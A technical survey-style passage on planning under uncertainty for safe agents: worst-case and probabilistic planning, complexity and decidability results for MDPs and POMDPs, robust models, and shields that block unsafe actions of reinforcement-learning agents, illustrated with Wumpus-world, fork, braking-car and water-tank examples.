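In the Wumpus world, a teaching example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent searches a four-by-four grid for gold. The monster that gives the example its name plays no part here. Some cells contain bottomless pits, and the agent feels a breeze in any cell next to one. It starts at (1,1), where there is no breeze, so both neighbouring cells are free of pits. It visits these cells, (1,2) and (2,1), and feels a breeze in each.

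Three unexplored cells border the visited ones: (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). The breeze at (1,2) means there is a pit in (1,3), (2,2) or both, and the breeze at (2,1) means there is a pit in (2,2), (3,1) or both. Five layouts of pits in these three cells fit both breezes. In the lecture slides *Uncertainty*, Blair (2018) calculates their probabilities, assuming that each cell contains a pit with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

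| (1,3) | (2,2) | (3,1) | Probability before the breezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pit | pit | pit | 0.008 |
| pit | pit | free | 0.032 |
| free | pit | pit | 0.032 |
| free | pit | free | 0.128 |
| pit | free | pit | 0.032 |

Each of the three cells contains a pit in at least one layout, so the agent cannot prove that any of them is safe. It can stay in the visited cells forever without harm, but no plan is certain to get it any further, so a worst-case planner stops. Michigan Tech's *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020) reproduces the textbook's caption for this position, which describes the agent as stuck.

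The three cells are not equally likely to contain a pit. The probabilities of the five layouts add up to 0.232, and those of the layouts with a pit at (1,3) add up to 0.072, so the chance of a pit there is 0.072/0.232, or about 0.31. By symmetry, it is the same at (3,1). At (2,2) it is 0.200/0.232, or about 0.86. A belief support leaves out these probabilities and records only that a pit is possible in each cell.

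The difference is even larger if pits are rare. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same calculation gives about 0.02 for (1,3) and 0.99 for (2,2). The same five layouts remain possible, so the worst-case planner still stops.

### The price in computation

Planners usually work from a compact description, such as a list of $n$ facts that may each be true or false. This gives $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n}$ sets of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states and more than $10^{308}$ sets of states.

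*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed the classification of how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to reach the goal. Such a plan may retry an action, on the assumption that repeated tries eventually succeed. Each problem in the classification is among the hardest in its complexity class.

| Problem | Form of the plan | Class | What the class allows |
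|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: known start, one outcome per action | list | PSPACE | memory polynomial in the length of the description |
| Several outcomes, full sight | branching | EXP | exponential time |
| Several starts or outcomes, no sensing | list | EXPSPACE | exponential memory |
| Several starts or outcomes, partial sight | branching | 2-EXP | doubly exponential time |

In classical planning, a state takes $n$ bits to store, and an algorithm can check whether a plan exists while holding few states in memory at once, even though the plan may be exponentially long.

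Branching is one of two things that make these plans harder to compute. When actions have several outcomes, the algorithm has to alternate between checking whether some action works and checking whether it works for every outcome. Complexity theorists have shown that algorithms with this alternation and polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in exponential time. An ordinary algorithm can find a plan in exponential time by writing out all $2^n$ states and working backwards from the goal.

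The other source of difficulty is hidden state. Without sensing, the plan is again a plain list of actions, but the algorithm has to track the set of states the world could be in. Recording which of the $2^n$ states are in that set can take $2^n$ bits, so the memory needed grows from polynomial to exponential. With partial sensing, the algorithm has to both track sets and branch, and exponential memory with alternation is equivalent to doubly exponential time.

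Rintanen explains that the exact probabilities don't affect whether a plan succeeds with probability 1, so a finite number of sets is enough to describe what the agent knows. But if a plan without sensing only has to succeed with some lower probability, such as 0.9, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

### What current planners solve

The classes describe the hardest problems, and many practical ones are much easier. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a planner for strong policies that uses the backward construction and stores states compactly. In its setting, actions and goals can require facts to be true but never false. A policy that works in one state therefore works in any state where the same facts and some others are true, so the planner has to store only the smallest sets of facts from which a policy works.

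FONDANT was tested on 213 standard problems that have a strong policy, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It solved all of them, the slowest in 12.2 seconds. PR2, a leading earlier planner, solved 204, and Geffner and Geffner's planner from 2018 solved 162. PR2 was slightly faster on average in six of the eight families of problems. The largest difference was in a family where a car has to choose roads on which it can replace a flat tyre. FONDANT solved all 40 of these problems, PR2 solved 32 and the 2018 planner solved 2. FONDANT also proved, in under four seconds each, that nine further problems have no strong policy. With such a proof, a designer knows to change the problem instead of waiting for a longer search.

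Deciding whether an agent can avoid hazards is often quicker when the agent has no goal to reach. Schmalz and Jain do this to test learned policies, looking for the action that takes the agent out of the safe set. Their algorithm starts with a candidate policy and repairs it wherever it turns out to be unsafe. It decided almost all of their problems, which have up to 80 integer variables, within a second. A method that works backwards from all the hazards has a better worst-case bound, but it ran out of memory because there were too many hazards to list.

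Planning remains harder when part of the state is hidden. In *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs*, Schutz, You and colleagues (2025) address problems where only the starting state is uncertain. One example is the Canadian Traveller Problem with known closure probabilities, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of roads that may be closed. Their planner stores the policy as a small graph, in which different observations can lead to the same continuation, instead of a tree that repeats it. They also tried it on a robot that maps forests. The planner achieves high success rates on large problems, but it minimises expected cost and can work from a sample of the possible starting states, so these rates do not prove that the policy will succeed from starting states outside the sample.

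### When no such plan exists

The main objection to worst-case planning is that often no such plan exists, as FONDANT's test problems illustrate. In the original version of one family, changing a tyre may fail, and only 3 of the 15 problems have a strong policy. In another family, some actions may have no effect, and no problem has one. Aminof and colleagues removed these failures from the problems for every planner, apparently as Geffner and Geffner had done. This is reasonable for comparing speed, but real tasks can still fail in these ways, as when a bolt is stuck.

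Assuming fairness would solve the problem of a stuck bolt, but not of permanent damage. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2000) describes a robot that has to lift a block by three positions, one per step, while a baby hits the robot at every step. Any hit may break the robot permanently. The block reaches the top if the robot survives the first two hits, but no policy can guarantee this, and a broken robot cannot retry. For such problems, Jensen and Veloso introduced "optimistic" plans, which can succeed but may not.

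Aminof and colleagues use a more precise fallback, the *best-effort* policy. A policy is best-effort if no other policy succeeds in every case where the first one does and in at least one more. Such a policy always exists. One way to build it is to follow a strong policy in every state that has one, and a weak policy in every other state from which the goal is still possible.

A best-effort policy can still be unsafe. On the Wumpus board, suppose that the gold lies beyond the three doubtful cells. If there are pits at (1,3) and (3,1), the only way out is through (2,2), so only a policy that enters (2,2) first can succeed in that layout. An agent following a best-effort policy may therefore step into (2,2), despite its 86% chance of containing a pit.

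### When the plan is too cautious

A plan may also be too slow to be useful because the agent checks everything before it acts. Huang and colleagues address this problem for a robot that repairs equipment on the Moon. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the plans, and nobody can verify them in advance. In one mission, a power module has failed and the spare is unusable. The only working modules are in a unit that is switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes.

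One method has the robot act on the planner's assumptions when it can undo the action, since a wrong assumption then only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, the robot checks every condition that the action requires. So the robot asks for permission and removes a failed module while it waits for the answer.

In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the robot never took an irreversible action under a false assumption. A robot that always acted on assumptions did so in 7% of the trials. The first robot's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a robot that checked the conditions of every action.

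The guarantee holds only if the measurements and the list of irreversible actions are correct. It also assumes that a reversible action attempted under the wrong conditions stops without changing anything. Driving would normally be listed as reversible, but Huang and colleagues note that the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust in 2009 and never got free.

### Why demand certainty at all

Worst-case plans are easiest to justify when nobody knows the probabilities, as with a new machine, a rare event or a person who adapts to the robot, because such a plan works without them as long as it accounts for every outcome that occurs. *Planning Against Nature*, a Czech research project at CIIRC, pursues such plans for an underwater vehicle that must collect samples in busy shipping lanes and reach its goal without hitting a ship. Rintanen points out that in manufacturing and engineering, designers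 can sometimes change the task so that some plan is certain to work. For example, a sign at a junction or a fence round a pit may be cheaper than a better planner.

A plan that must work in every case is guaranteed only for the outcomes on its list of possibilities. A strong policy for a car that never gets a flat tyre guarantees nothing on a road with nails. Adding outcomes to the list makes a plan harder to find, because it must work for all of them. If the Wumpus agent's breeze sensor can miss a pit, then sensing no breeze at (1,1) doesn't prove that the neighbouring cells are safe, so a worst-case planner never leaves that cell.

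## Plans that accept a small probability of harm

A worst-case planner on the Wumpus board never leaves the visited cells, even if the next cell has only a 2% chance of containing a pit. A planner that uses probabilities can take that step, but someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable and express that decision in a form the planner can use.

### Three ways to weigh harm

The simplest form is a *penalty*. The designer adds a fixed cost $C$ for every harm, and the planner minimises the total. If it measures cost in steps, the total is

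$$\text{expected steps} + C \times \text{expected number of harms}.$$

A *constrained MDP* counts harm separately. The planner minimises expected steps, but considers only policies whose expected amount of harm stays within a budget. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that any harm occurs at all:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever enters a hazard}) \le \delta.$$

A limit on the expected number of harms and a limit on the probability of any harm (a chance constraint) differ when harm can happen more than once. Suppose a warehouse robot loses track of its position on one trip in a hundred and scrapes ten shelves each time. It averages 0.1 scrapes per trip, but the probability of any scrape is only 1%. The robot therefore exceeds a limit of 0.05 expected scrapes per trip but meets a 5% chance constraint. Any plan that meets the first limit also meets the second, because the probability of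 at least one harm never exceeds the expected number of harms.

A chance constraint also treats a minor scrape and a serious crash the same. Tail-risk measures account for how severe the worst outcomes are. The *value at risk* at the 5% level is the smallest loss that the robot exceeds on at most 5% of trips, and the *conditional value at risk* is the average loss over the worst 5%. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 and happens on 1% of trips, and the other trips have no loss. The value at risk is zero because crashes are too rare to reach the 5% cut-off, but the conditional value at risk is 200 because crashes make up a fifth of the worst 5% of trips. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, note that a planner can apply either measure to how far a robot might penetrate an obstacle.

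### Solving the fork

The robot at the fork has four simple plans. It can cross the suspect cell without looking, cross after one clear reading, cross after two clear readings, or take the long route. In the second and third plans, it switches to the long route at the first "pit" reading.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. The odds of a pit start at 1 to 9. A clear reading is nine times as likely without a pit as with one, so it divides the odds by nine. After one clear reading they are 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2%, and after two they are 1 to 729, or 0.14%. A "pit" reading multiplies the odds by nine, so if it comes first, it makes them even.

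The first reading is clear with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The one-reading plan therefore takes $1 + 0.82 \times 4 + 0.18 \times 10 = 6.08$ steps on average. (This counts planned steps, ignoring the fact that a fall ends the trip early.)

| Plan | Expected planned steps | Risk of a fall, from the start | Risk at the moment of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 4 | 10% | 10% |
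| One clear reading | 6.08 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Two clear readings | 7.44 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Long route | 10 | 0 | does not cross |

The two risk columns differ because a robot that takes readings crosses on only some of its trips, and all the falls happen on those. The one-reading plan meets a 1% limit if risk is measured from the start of the trip, but exceeds it if risk is measured at the moment of crossing. The risk from the start matters to an operator who counts accidents per trip, while a supervisor who has to approve each crossing cares about the risk at that moment.

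With a penalty, the best of the four plans depends on $C$. Crossing without looking is best until $C$ reaches about 23, one reading is best up to about 151, two readings up to about 2,560, and the long route beyond that. A penalty of 10,000 therefore removes the risk here, but only because the detour is short. If the long route took 30 steps, two readings would be best under the same penalty, with a 0.1% risk of a fall. Under any finite penalty, the planner will accept some risk if the safe route is long enough, and the designer cannot tell from the penalty alone how much risk it will accept.

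Limits on average risk can have odd results too. Suppose the limit is 5% from the start and the planner may choose among the four plans at random. To minimize the average number of steps, the planner crosses without looking on four trips out of nine and takes one reading on the other five. This takes 5.16 steps on average and has an average risk of exactly 5%, but the risk is 10% on the trips without a reading.

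At a penalty of about 23, the two plans in this mixture score the same. A planner can therefore meet a risk limit by *dual ascent*, which raises the penalty when the planned risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below it. *Planning under uncertainty in safety-critical systems* (Jamgochian, 2024) used this method to extend constrained planning to POMDPs with continuous states, actions and observations, though only for relatively small problems. For larger ones, the planner chose among ready-made manoeuvres instead of single actions. If every manoeuvre respects the constraint, the plan does too, however little time the planner has.

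### When a reading is worth its cost

With a penalty of 100, crossing without looking totals 14 and the long route totals 10, so a robot without a sensor takes the long route. The one-reading plan totals 7.08, including the step the reading takes, so the reading saves almost three steps on average.

Information has this kind of value only if it could change what the robot does. With a penalty of 5, the robot would cross even after a "pit" reading, so it should not use a step to get one. For a worst-case planner, the reading has no value at any penalty, because a sensor that can be wrong never removes a state from the belief support.

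A POMDP planner can weigh readings against movements by treating each belief as a state. Taking a reading is an ordinary action that changes the probability of a pit from 10% to either 1.2% or 50%. A search over beliefs also finds plans outside the four in the table. With a penalty of 100, the robot should look again after a "pit" reading, since half of those are false alarms. It should cross once it has one more clear reading than "pit" readings, and give up once it has two more "pit" readings than clear ones. This plan lowers the total cost from 7.08 to 6.99 but raises the risk of a fall from 1.0% to 1.1%, so it would violate a 1% limit.

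### How risk adds up

The two-reading plan has a 0.1% risk of a fall per trip. Over 1,000 trips past different forks, the chance of at least one fall is 63%, calculated the same way as for the agent that passes through a thousand refuges.

To keep the total risk over all 1,000 trips at 1%, the robot can accept a risk of only about 0.001% per trip. It then needs four clear readings before each crossing. The average trip takes 9.66 steps, so the short route loses nearly all of its advantage.

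This calculation assumes that each trip carries an independent risk. If the robot uses the same fork every day and has crossed safely once, it knows there is no pit and can cross again without risk. But a patch of ice that might make it slip is dangerous every time.

Risk also adds up within a single route. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) models a robot that slips sideways with probability $\varepsilon$, half the time to each side. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and there is a drop on one side, each step has a 1% chance of a fall, and ten steps have a 9.6% chance. The probability of surviving a route is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the safest route. Another approach divides the allowed risk in advance among the steps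 or obstacles. The total risk then never exceeds the sum of the shares, even if the risks are related.

### What an algorithm can decide

The fork is small enough to solve by hand. Any finite POMDP with a fixed number of steps has finitely many possible histories, so a computer can in principle check them all. But many safety requirements have no time limit, and some questions about them have no general algorithm.

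| Question about a POMDP without a time limit | Status |
|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid harm with probability 1? | decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach the goal with probability 1? | decidable, EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it reach the goal with a probability as close to 1 as we like? | undecidable |
| Can it keep the probability of harm at or below a given limit? | undecidable |
| What is the lowest achievable probability of harm, to a given precision? | computable |
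| What is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal, to a given precision? | not computable |

An algorithm can compute the lowest achievable risk to any precision but cannot always tell whether that risk is within a limit. If the lowest risk is 0.4% and the limit is 1%, a rough estimate is enough to tell. If the two are exactly equal, an estimate of any finite precision leaves the question open, and no algorithm can recognise every such case.

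Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, showed how to compute the lowest achievable risk. This is difficult because an agent's doubt may shrink forever without disappearing. In one example, the agent receives the same signal whether it has become permanently safe or is still in danger. After $n$ signals, the probability of danger is $2/(3^n+1)$, which is 20% after two signals and 7% after three, but never zero. Their algorithm allows a small error $\varepsilon$ and stops exploring a belief once at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability lies on a set of states from which the agent can be sure to avoid harm. From every other belief, harm has at least some fixed probability within a bounded number of steps, so the chance of continuing forever without stopping or suffering harm is zero. The upper and lower bounds on the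 risk therefore converge.

This result is less useful than it sounds, because a robot can often avoid harm by standing still. Usually it also has to reach a goal, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching the goal in every POMDP. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), this is true even if the answer may be off by a third. If the agent can see its state, an algorithm can compute the same probability in polynomial time.

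Reaching the goal with certainty is also different from getting as close to certainty as we like. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that can wait or commit. For example, a robot may be waiting for a bolt it cannot see to slide open. Each second, a closed bolt opens with probability 0.5, and if the robot pushes the door too early, the door jams for good. Waiting ten seconds gives the robot a 99.9% chance of getting through. Waiting longer raises that chance but never makes success certain.

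### Reducing certainty to belief supports

Questions about whether an agent can avoid harm or reach a goal with probability 1 are easier because, as in Rintanen's problems, the exact probabilities do not matter. A planner can therefore replace beliefs with a graph of belief supports. To check whether the agent can avoid harm with probability 1, the planner computes the safe set on this graph. It deletes every support that contains a hazard, then keeps deleting supports in which every action might lead to a deleted one. An agent that starts in any remaining support can stay safe. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) explain in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* that reaching a goal with probability 1 is equivalent to strong cyclic planning.

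A POMDP with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ belief supports, so the method takes exponential time. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, completed the proof that some problems of this kind require exponential time. Rintanen's doubly exponential result for planning with partial observability is consistent with this, because he measured time against the size of a compact description, in which $k$ facts give $2^k$ states. If the policy may use only a small, fixed amount of memory, the problem of reaching the goal is NP-complete, and the 2015 paper reports solving large instances with standard logic solvers.

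Whether a plan is certain to succeed depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the answer remains correct if the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, provided it lists the right outcomes. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this as a reason to study questions about certainty.

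The reduction can fail when the question is whether the agent has *any* chance of staying safe. Suppose a robot's axle is either sound or cracked, and the robot cannot tell which. If the axle is sound, the robot is safe forever, but a cracked axle may break at any step. The belief support is {sound, cracked} until the axle breaks. If we treat this support as a single state that may lead to a break at every step, the axle seems certain to break eventually. The 2009 paper uses an example with this structure to show that the graph of supports gives the wrong answer. The graph treats a single uncertain fact as a new risk at every step, which is the same mistake as adding up the risk of a fixed pit over many crossings.

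Two recent papers identify classes of POMDPs in which harder questions become decidable. Fijalkow and colleagues study *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so once the agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. The fork belongs to this class because the pit never moves and the robot's steps never fail. A problem with a pedestrian moving unseen behind a van does not, because the pedestrian's earlier position does not determine their current one. An algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching the goal in posterior-deterministic POMDPs, but it takes triply exponential time.

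Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, study POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state again and again. They adapt a standard example in which an agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a deadly tiger. Listening gives an unreliable hint, but in their version it occasionally reveals the tiger's position for certain. These revelations keep the agent's uncertainty from building up indefinitely. The belief support, which is the set of states the agent considers possible, is then enough to decide some long-run questions that are undecidable in general, such as whether the agent can ensure it eventually stops entering a given area.

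### A planner that deletes risky actions

Practical planners avoid these limits by looking a fixed number of steps ahead and sampling what might happen. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner is a recent example. It represents a belief by *particles*, a collection of possible states, and works like this:

1. From the current belief, it simulates an action and an observation, which lead to a new belief. Repeating this builds a tree of possible futures, with more simulations for promising actions.
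2. For each new belief, it checks what share of the particles is in safe states. It does this both before and after taking the simulated observation into account.
3. If the share is below the required level, such as 99%, it deletes the action that led there. It then recalculates the values further up the tree as if it had never tried that action.
4. If the belief passes, it drops the unsafe particles before looking further ahead, because a robot that is still running must have survived so far.
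5. When time runs out, it returns the best remaining action.

Planners based on dual ascent are guaranteed to meet their constraint only after unlimited computation. Until then, their value estimates can include unsafe actions. This planner, by contrast, can stop at any time with a tree in which every sampled belief has passed the check. In experiments on several simulated continuous problems, the action it chose was much safer than the one chosen by a dual-ascent planner, even after very few simulations. Its action also consistently had better reward.

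The required level applies to each belief separately, so it limits the risk of a whole trip less tightly. A robot that takes a 1% risk at each of 20 steps has a total risk of about 18%. In another way, the rule is stricter than a chance constraint. At the fork, a 99% requirement rules out crossing after one clear reading, when the risk is 1.2%. After two clear readings, crossing passes the first check, which is made before the next observation. But if the robot can feel itself fall, one possible observation would make it certain that it is in the pit. That belief fails the second check, so a complete search would forbid crossing at any risk above zero.

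*ConstrainedZero* (2024) applies a chance constraint more directly, using a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a belief. A target level of safety then replaces a tuned penalty. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network learns from simulations made in advance, so its error on real data is unknown.

A stricter safety level also makes plans harder to find. The planner in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) keeps a margin around obstacles to allow for errors in its model of the vehicle. Requiring a higher probability of safety widens the margin and leaves less free space, so the planner may find no path even though a safe one exists.

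### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their results are only as accurate as the prior and the sensor model. For example, the estimated risk of crossing at the fork changes considerably under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk after one clear reading | Risk after two |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| Prior of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.53% |
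| Sensor correct 80% of the time | 2.7% | 0.69% |
| Second reading always repeats the first | 1.2% | 1.2% |

When the probabilities in a model are uncertain, one option is to plan for a whole set of models. A *robust MDP* replaces each exact probability with a range, and the planner looks for the policy that performs best in the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests basing the ranges on the confidence intervals around estimates from data. Sometimes the planner is unsure which of a few distinct models is right, for example because experts disagree. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) compute a single policy that performs best in the worst case over such a list, and show that the problem is a special case of planning for a set of possible priors.

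This protection makes plans slower. Suppose the prior at the fork could be as high as 0.2, and the sensor's accuracy as low as 0.8. Two clear readings then leave a risk of up to 1.5%, so a 1% limit at the moment of crossing requires a third. If the original numbers were right, the average trip takes 8.61 steps instead of 7.44.

Planning for a set of models is also harder to compute. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), finding the best policy is NP-hard for general sets, even if the agent can see its state. A common simplification, also used in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026), is to assume the worst-case probabilities for each state and action independently. This can make a plan too cautious. For example, even if a floor is either wet or dry throughout, the worst case may combine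 the long braking distance of a wet floor with a drawback that only a dry floor has.

A designer can also calculate how much error a finished policy tolerates. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this for sensor models in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. Larger errors can only make the worst case worse, so their algorithm finds the largest tolerable error by repeatedly halving an interval. It handles problems with tens of thousands of states. The running time is polynomial if the errors may vary with the history, but it can be exponential if the error is fixed but unknown.

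At the fork, the one-reading plan has a risk of 1.0% measured from the start, so a 1% limit leaves no room for a worse sensor. The two-reading plan stays within the limit as long as the sensor misses a pit at most 31.6% of the time on each reading. With the original sensor, the two-reading plan meets the limit whatever the prior, because even if there were certainly a pit, the chance of two false clear readings would be only 1%. But a smeared lens that repeats its first mistake is far outside the plan's tolerance. Only tests of the sensor can show whether its errors are rare and independent enough.

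## Shields that block unsafe actions

The methods described so far make a planner safe, but many machines run a policy that nobody can fully check, such as a neural network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action against a model of the environment and blocks those that could lead to harm. It works the same way however the agent chooses its actions.

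A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent propose any action but overrides unsafe proposals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced both designs for learning agents. It developed a 2015 proposal by Bloem and others to attach shields to systems that react to inputs.

A post-shield also works with a policy that was trained without one. When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can penalise the proposed action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Under either rule, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a test on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three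 actions and received no penalties found the best route.

### Computing the safe set

A shield needs to know the safe set. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the states $S$ that are not in the set of hazards $H$, and repeatedly deleting those with no action that surely stays inside:

$$W_0 = S \setminus H, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its outcomes in } W_i \,\}$$

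When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the safe set. With finitely many states, the process always reaches such a pass, because every earlier pass deletes at least one state. The shield then allows an action in $s$ exactly when all its outcomes lie in $W$.

A car is driving towards a wall at a speed between 0 and 3 cells per step. In each step, it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves forward at the new speed. The pair $(d, v)$ describes a car $d$ cells from the wall at speed $v$. The car crashes if $d$ reaches zero or less.

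The first pass deletes (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), because even a braking car hits the wall in the next step. The second pass deletes (3,3), because holding speed there causes a crash and braking leads to (1,2), which the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes nothing. The car can still brake from (4,3) to (2,2), then to (1,1), and then stop.

The shield's rules follow from this set. The table shows the distances at which each rule applies.

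| Speed | Losing state | Must brake | May brake or hold speed | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–3 | 4–6 | – | 7 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
| 1 | – | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 0 | – | – | 1 | 2 or more |

At (4,3) the shield allows only braking. A simpler filter that blocked only immediate collisions would let the car hold its speed and reach (1,3), where nothing can prevent the crash.

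If the wall's location is uncertain, the shield only needs to check the nearest possible location, because extra distance never makes an action less safe. If the wall could be anywhere from four to nine cells away, a car moving through fog at speed 3 has to brake as if it were four cells away.

Shields can also enforce rules about timing. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until there are four litres, because three seconds of outflow could drain three. The state includes the time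 since the valve last moved, and the calculation covers 602 states and takes less than a second.

### Safe and maximally permissive

A *classical shield* allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in $W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one such action, so the shield never blocks every action. Since the agent starts in $W$ and $W$ contains no hazards, the agent never reaches one.

The agent must therefore start in the safe set, the shield must have access to the current state, and every action must pass through the shield before it takes effect. The model must also include every outcome that can happen. If ice makes the brakes fail once at (4,3), the car slides to (1,3) even though the shield worked as designed.

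In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something the shield's model rules out, the shield allows every action from then on. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the calculation counts any mismatch as a win for the agent. A designer can treat a mismatch as an alarm and have the machine stop, if stopping is still safe.

A shield is *maximally permissive* if it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. A classical shield also has this property, because it blocks an action only if some outcome in the model lies outside $W$, where the environment can force harm. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which the action creates some risk of harm, whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be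 unsafe in at least one environment that fits the model.

Both properties are possible together because the requirement is zero harm. If the agent can stay inside either of two sets of states forever, it can also stay inside their union forever, so there is a single largest safe set. The shield can then allow or block each action based on the current state alone, regardless of what the agent would have done in other states.

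A shield is "maximally permissive" only relative to its model. If the brakes can fail on any attempt in the model, the algorithm deletes every state in which the car is moving. The shield then keeps the car parked, even if the real brakes fail only once in a million attempts.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, each reported shield took at most two seconds to compute. Without a shield, a simulated car learning to drive round a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded cars never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and did not change the agent's score.

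### When the state is hidden

If the agent cannot see its state, the shield can use the safe set of belief supports instead. It allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is in that set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines such shields with deep reinforcement learning. Its shields also block actions that lead to dead ends, so the goal remains reachable.

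Such a shield needs only a list of possible transitions. If it only has to prevent harm, the list must include every possible transition but can also include some that never happen, because the extra ones just make the shield more cautious. If the shield also has to keep the goal reachable, the list must be exact, because a transition that never happens could make the goal seem reachable from a dead end.

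Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six simulated grid problems, with 5,000 training episodes each. For one standard learning algorithm, they counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule and averaged the counts over the six problems.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
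| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield gradually gave the agent time to learn to avoid the actions the shield had blocked. This may be good enough where a violation is merely a nuisance, but only the agent that kept its shield had no violations. Giving an unshielded agent its belief support helped it learn faster but did not make it safe.

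A shield does not steer the agent towards the goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, but there is no guaranteed limit on how many steps this takes. In a problem where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, a shielded agent acting at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

At the fork, a belief-support shield never allows the short route, because clear readings from a sensor that can miss a pit never remove the pit from the belief support. After ten clear readings in a row, the odds of a pit are about one in 31 billion, but the shield still blocks the crossing. If the sensor gave false alarms but never missed a pit, one clear reading would remove the pit from the belief support, and the shield would let the robot cross.

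The exponential number of belief supports limits these shields to small problems. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all of these shields allow it.

Problems can arise where the agent crosses from one part to another. In the wall example, a shield responsible only for the cells far from the wall would not stop the car from leaving its area at speed 3, three cells from the wall. The neighbouring shield must therefore handle every state in which the agent might arrive. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compute each shield for a deliberately broad set of arrival states. This can make the shield too cautious, and if any of these states is already a losing state, the division does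 not work.

For a maze with 257 states, dividing the shield cut the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. With 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds, while computing the divided one took 1,605. The paper describes an overall gain of two orders of magnitude in problem size. But the largest problem whose size is given in its table of computing times has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield handled.

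### Shields that allow some risk

A designer may prefer a shield that permits a small probability of harm to one that keeps the car parked. The usual approach sets a threshold for each action. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of harm from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the lowest achievable probability after taking action $a$ there. A *δ-shield* allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s).$$

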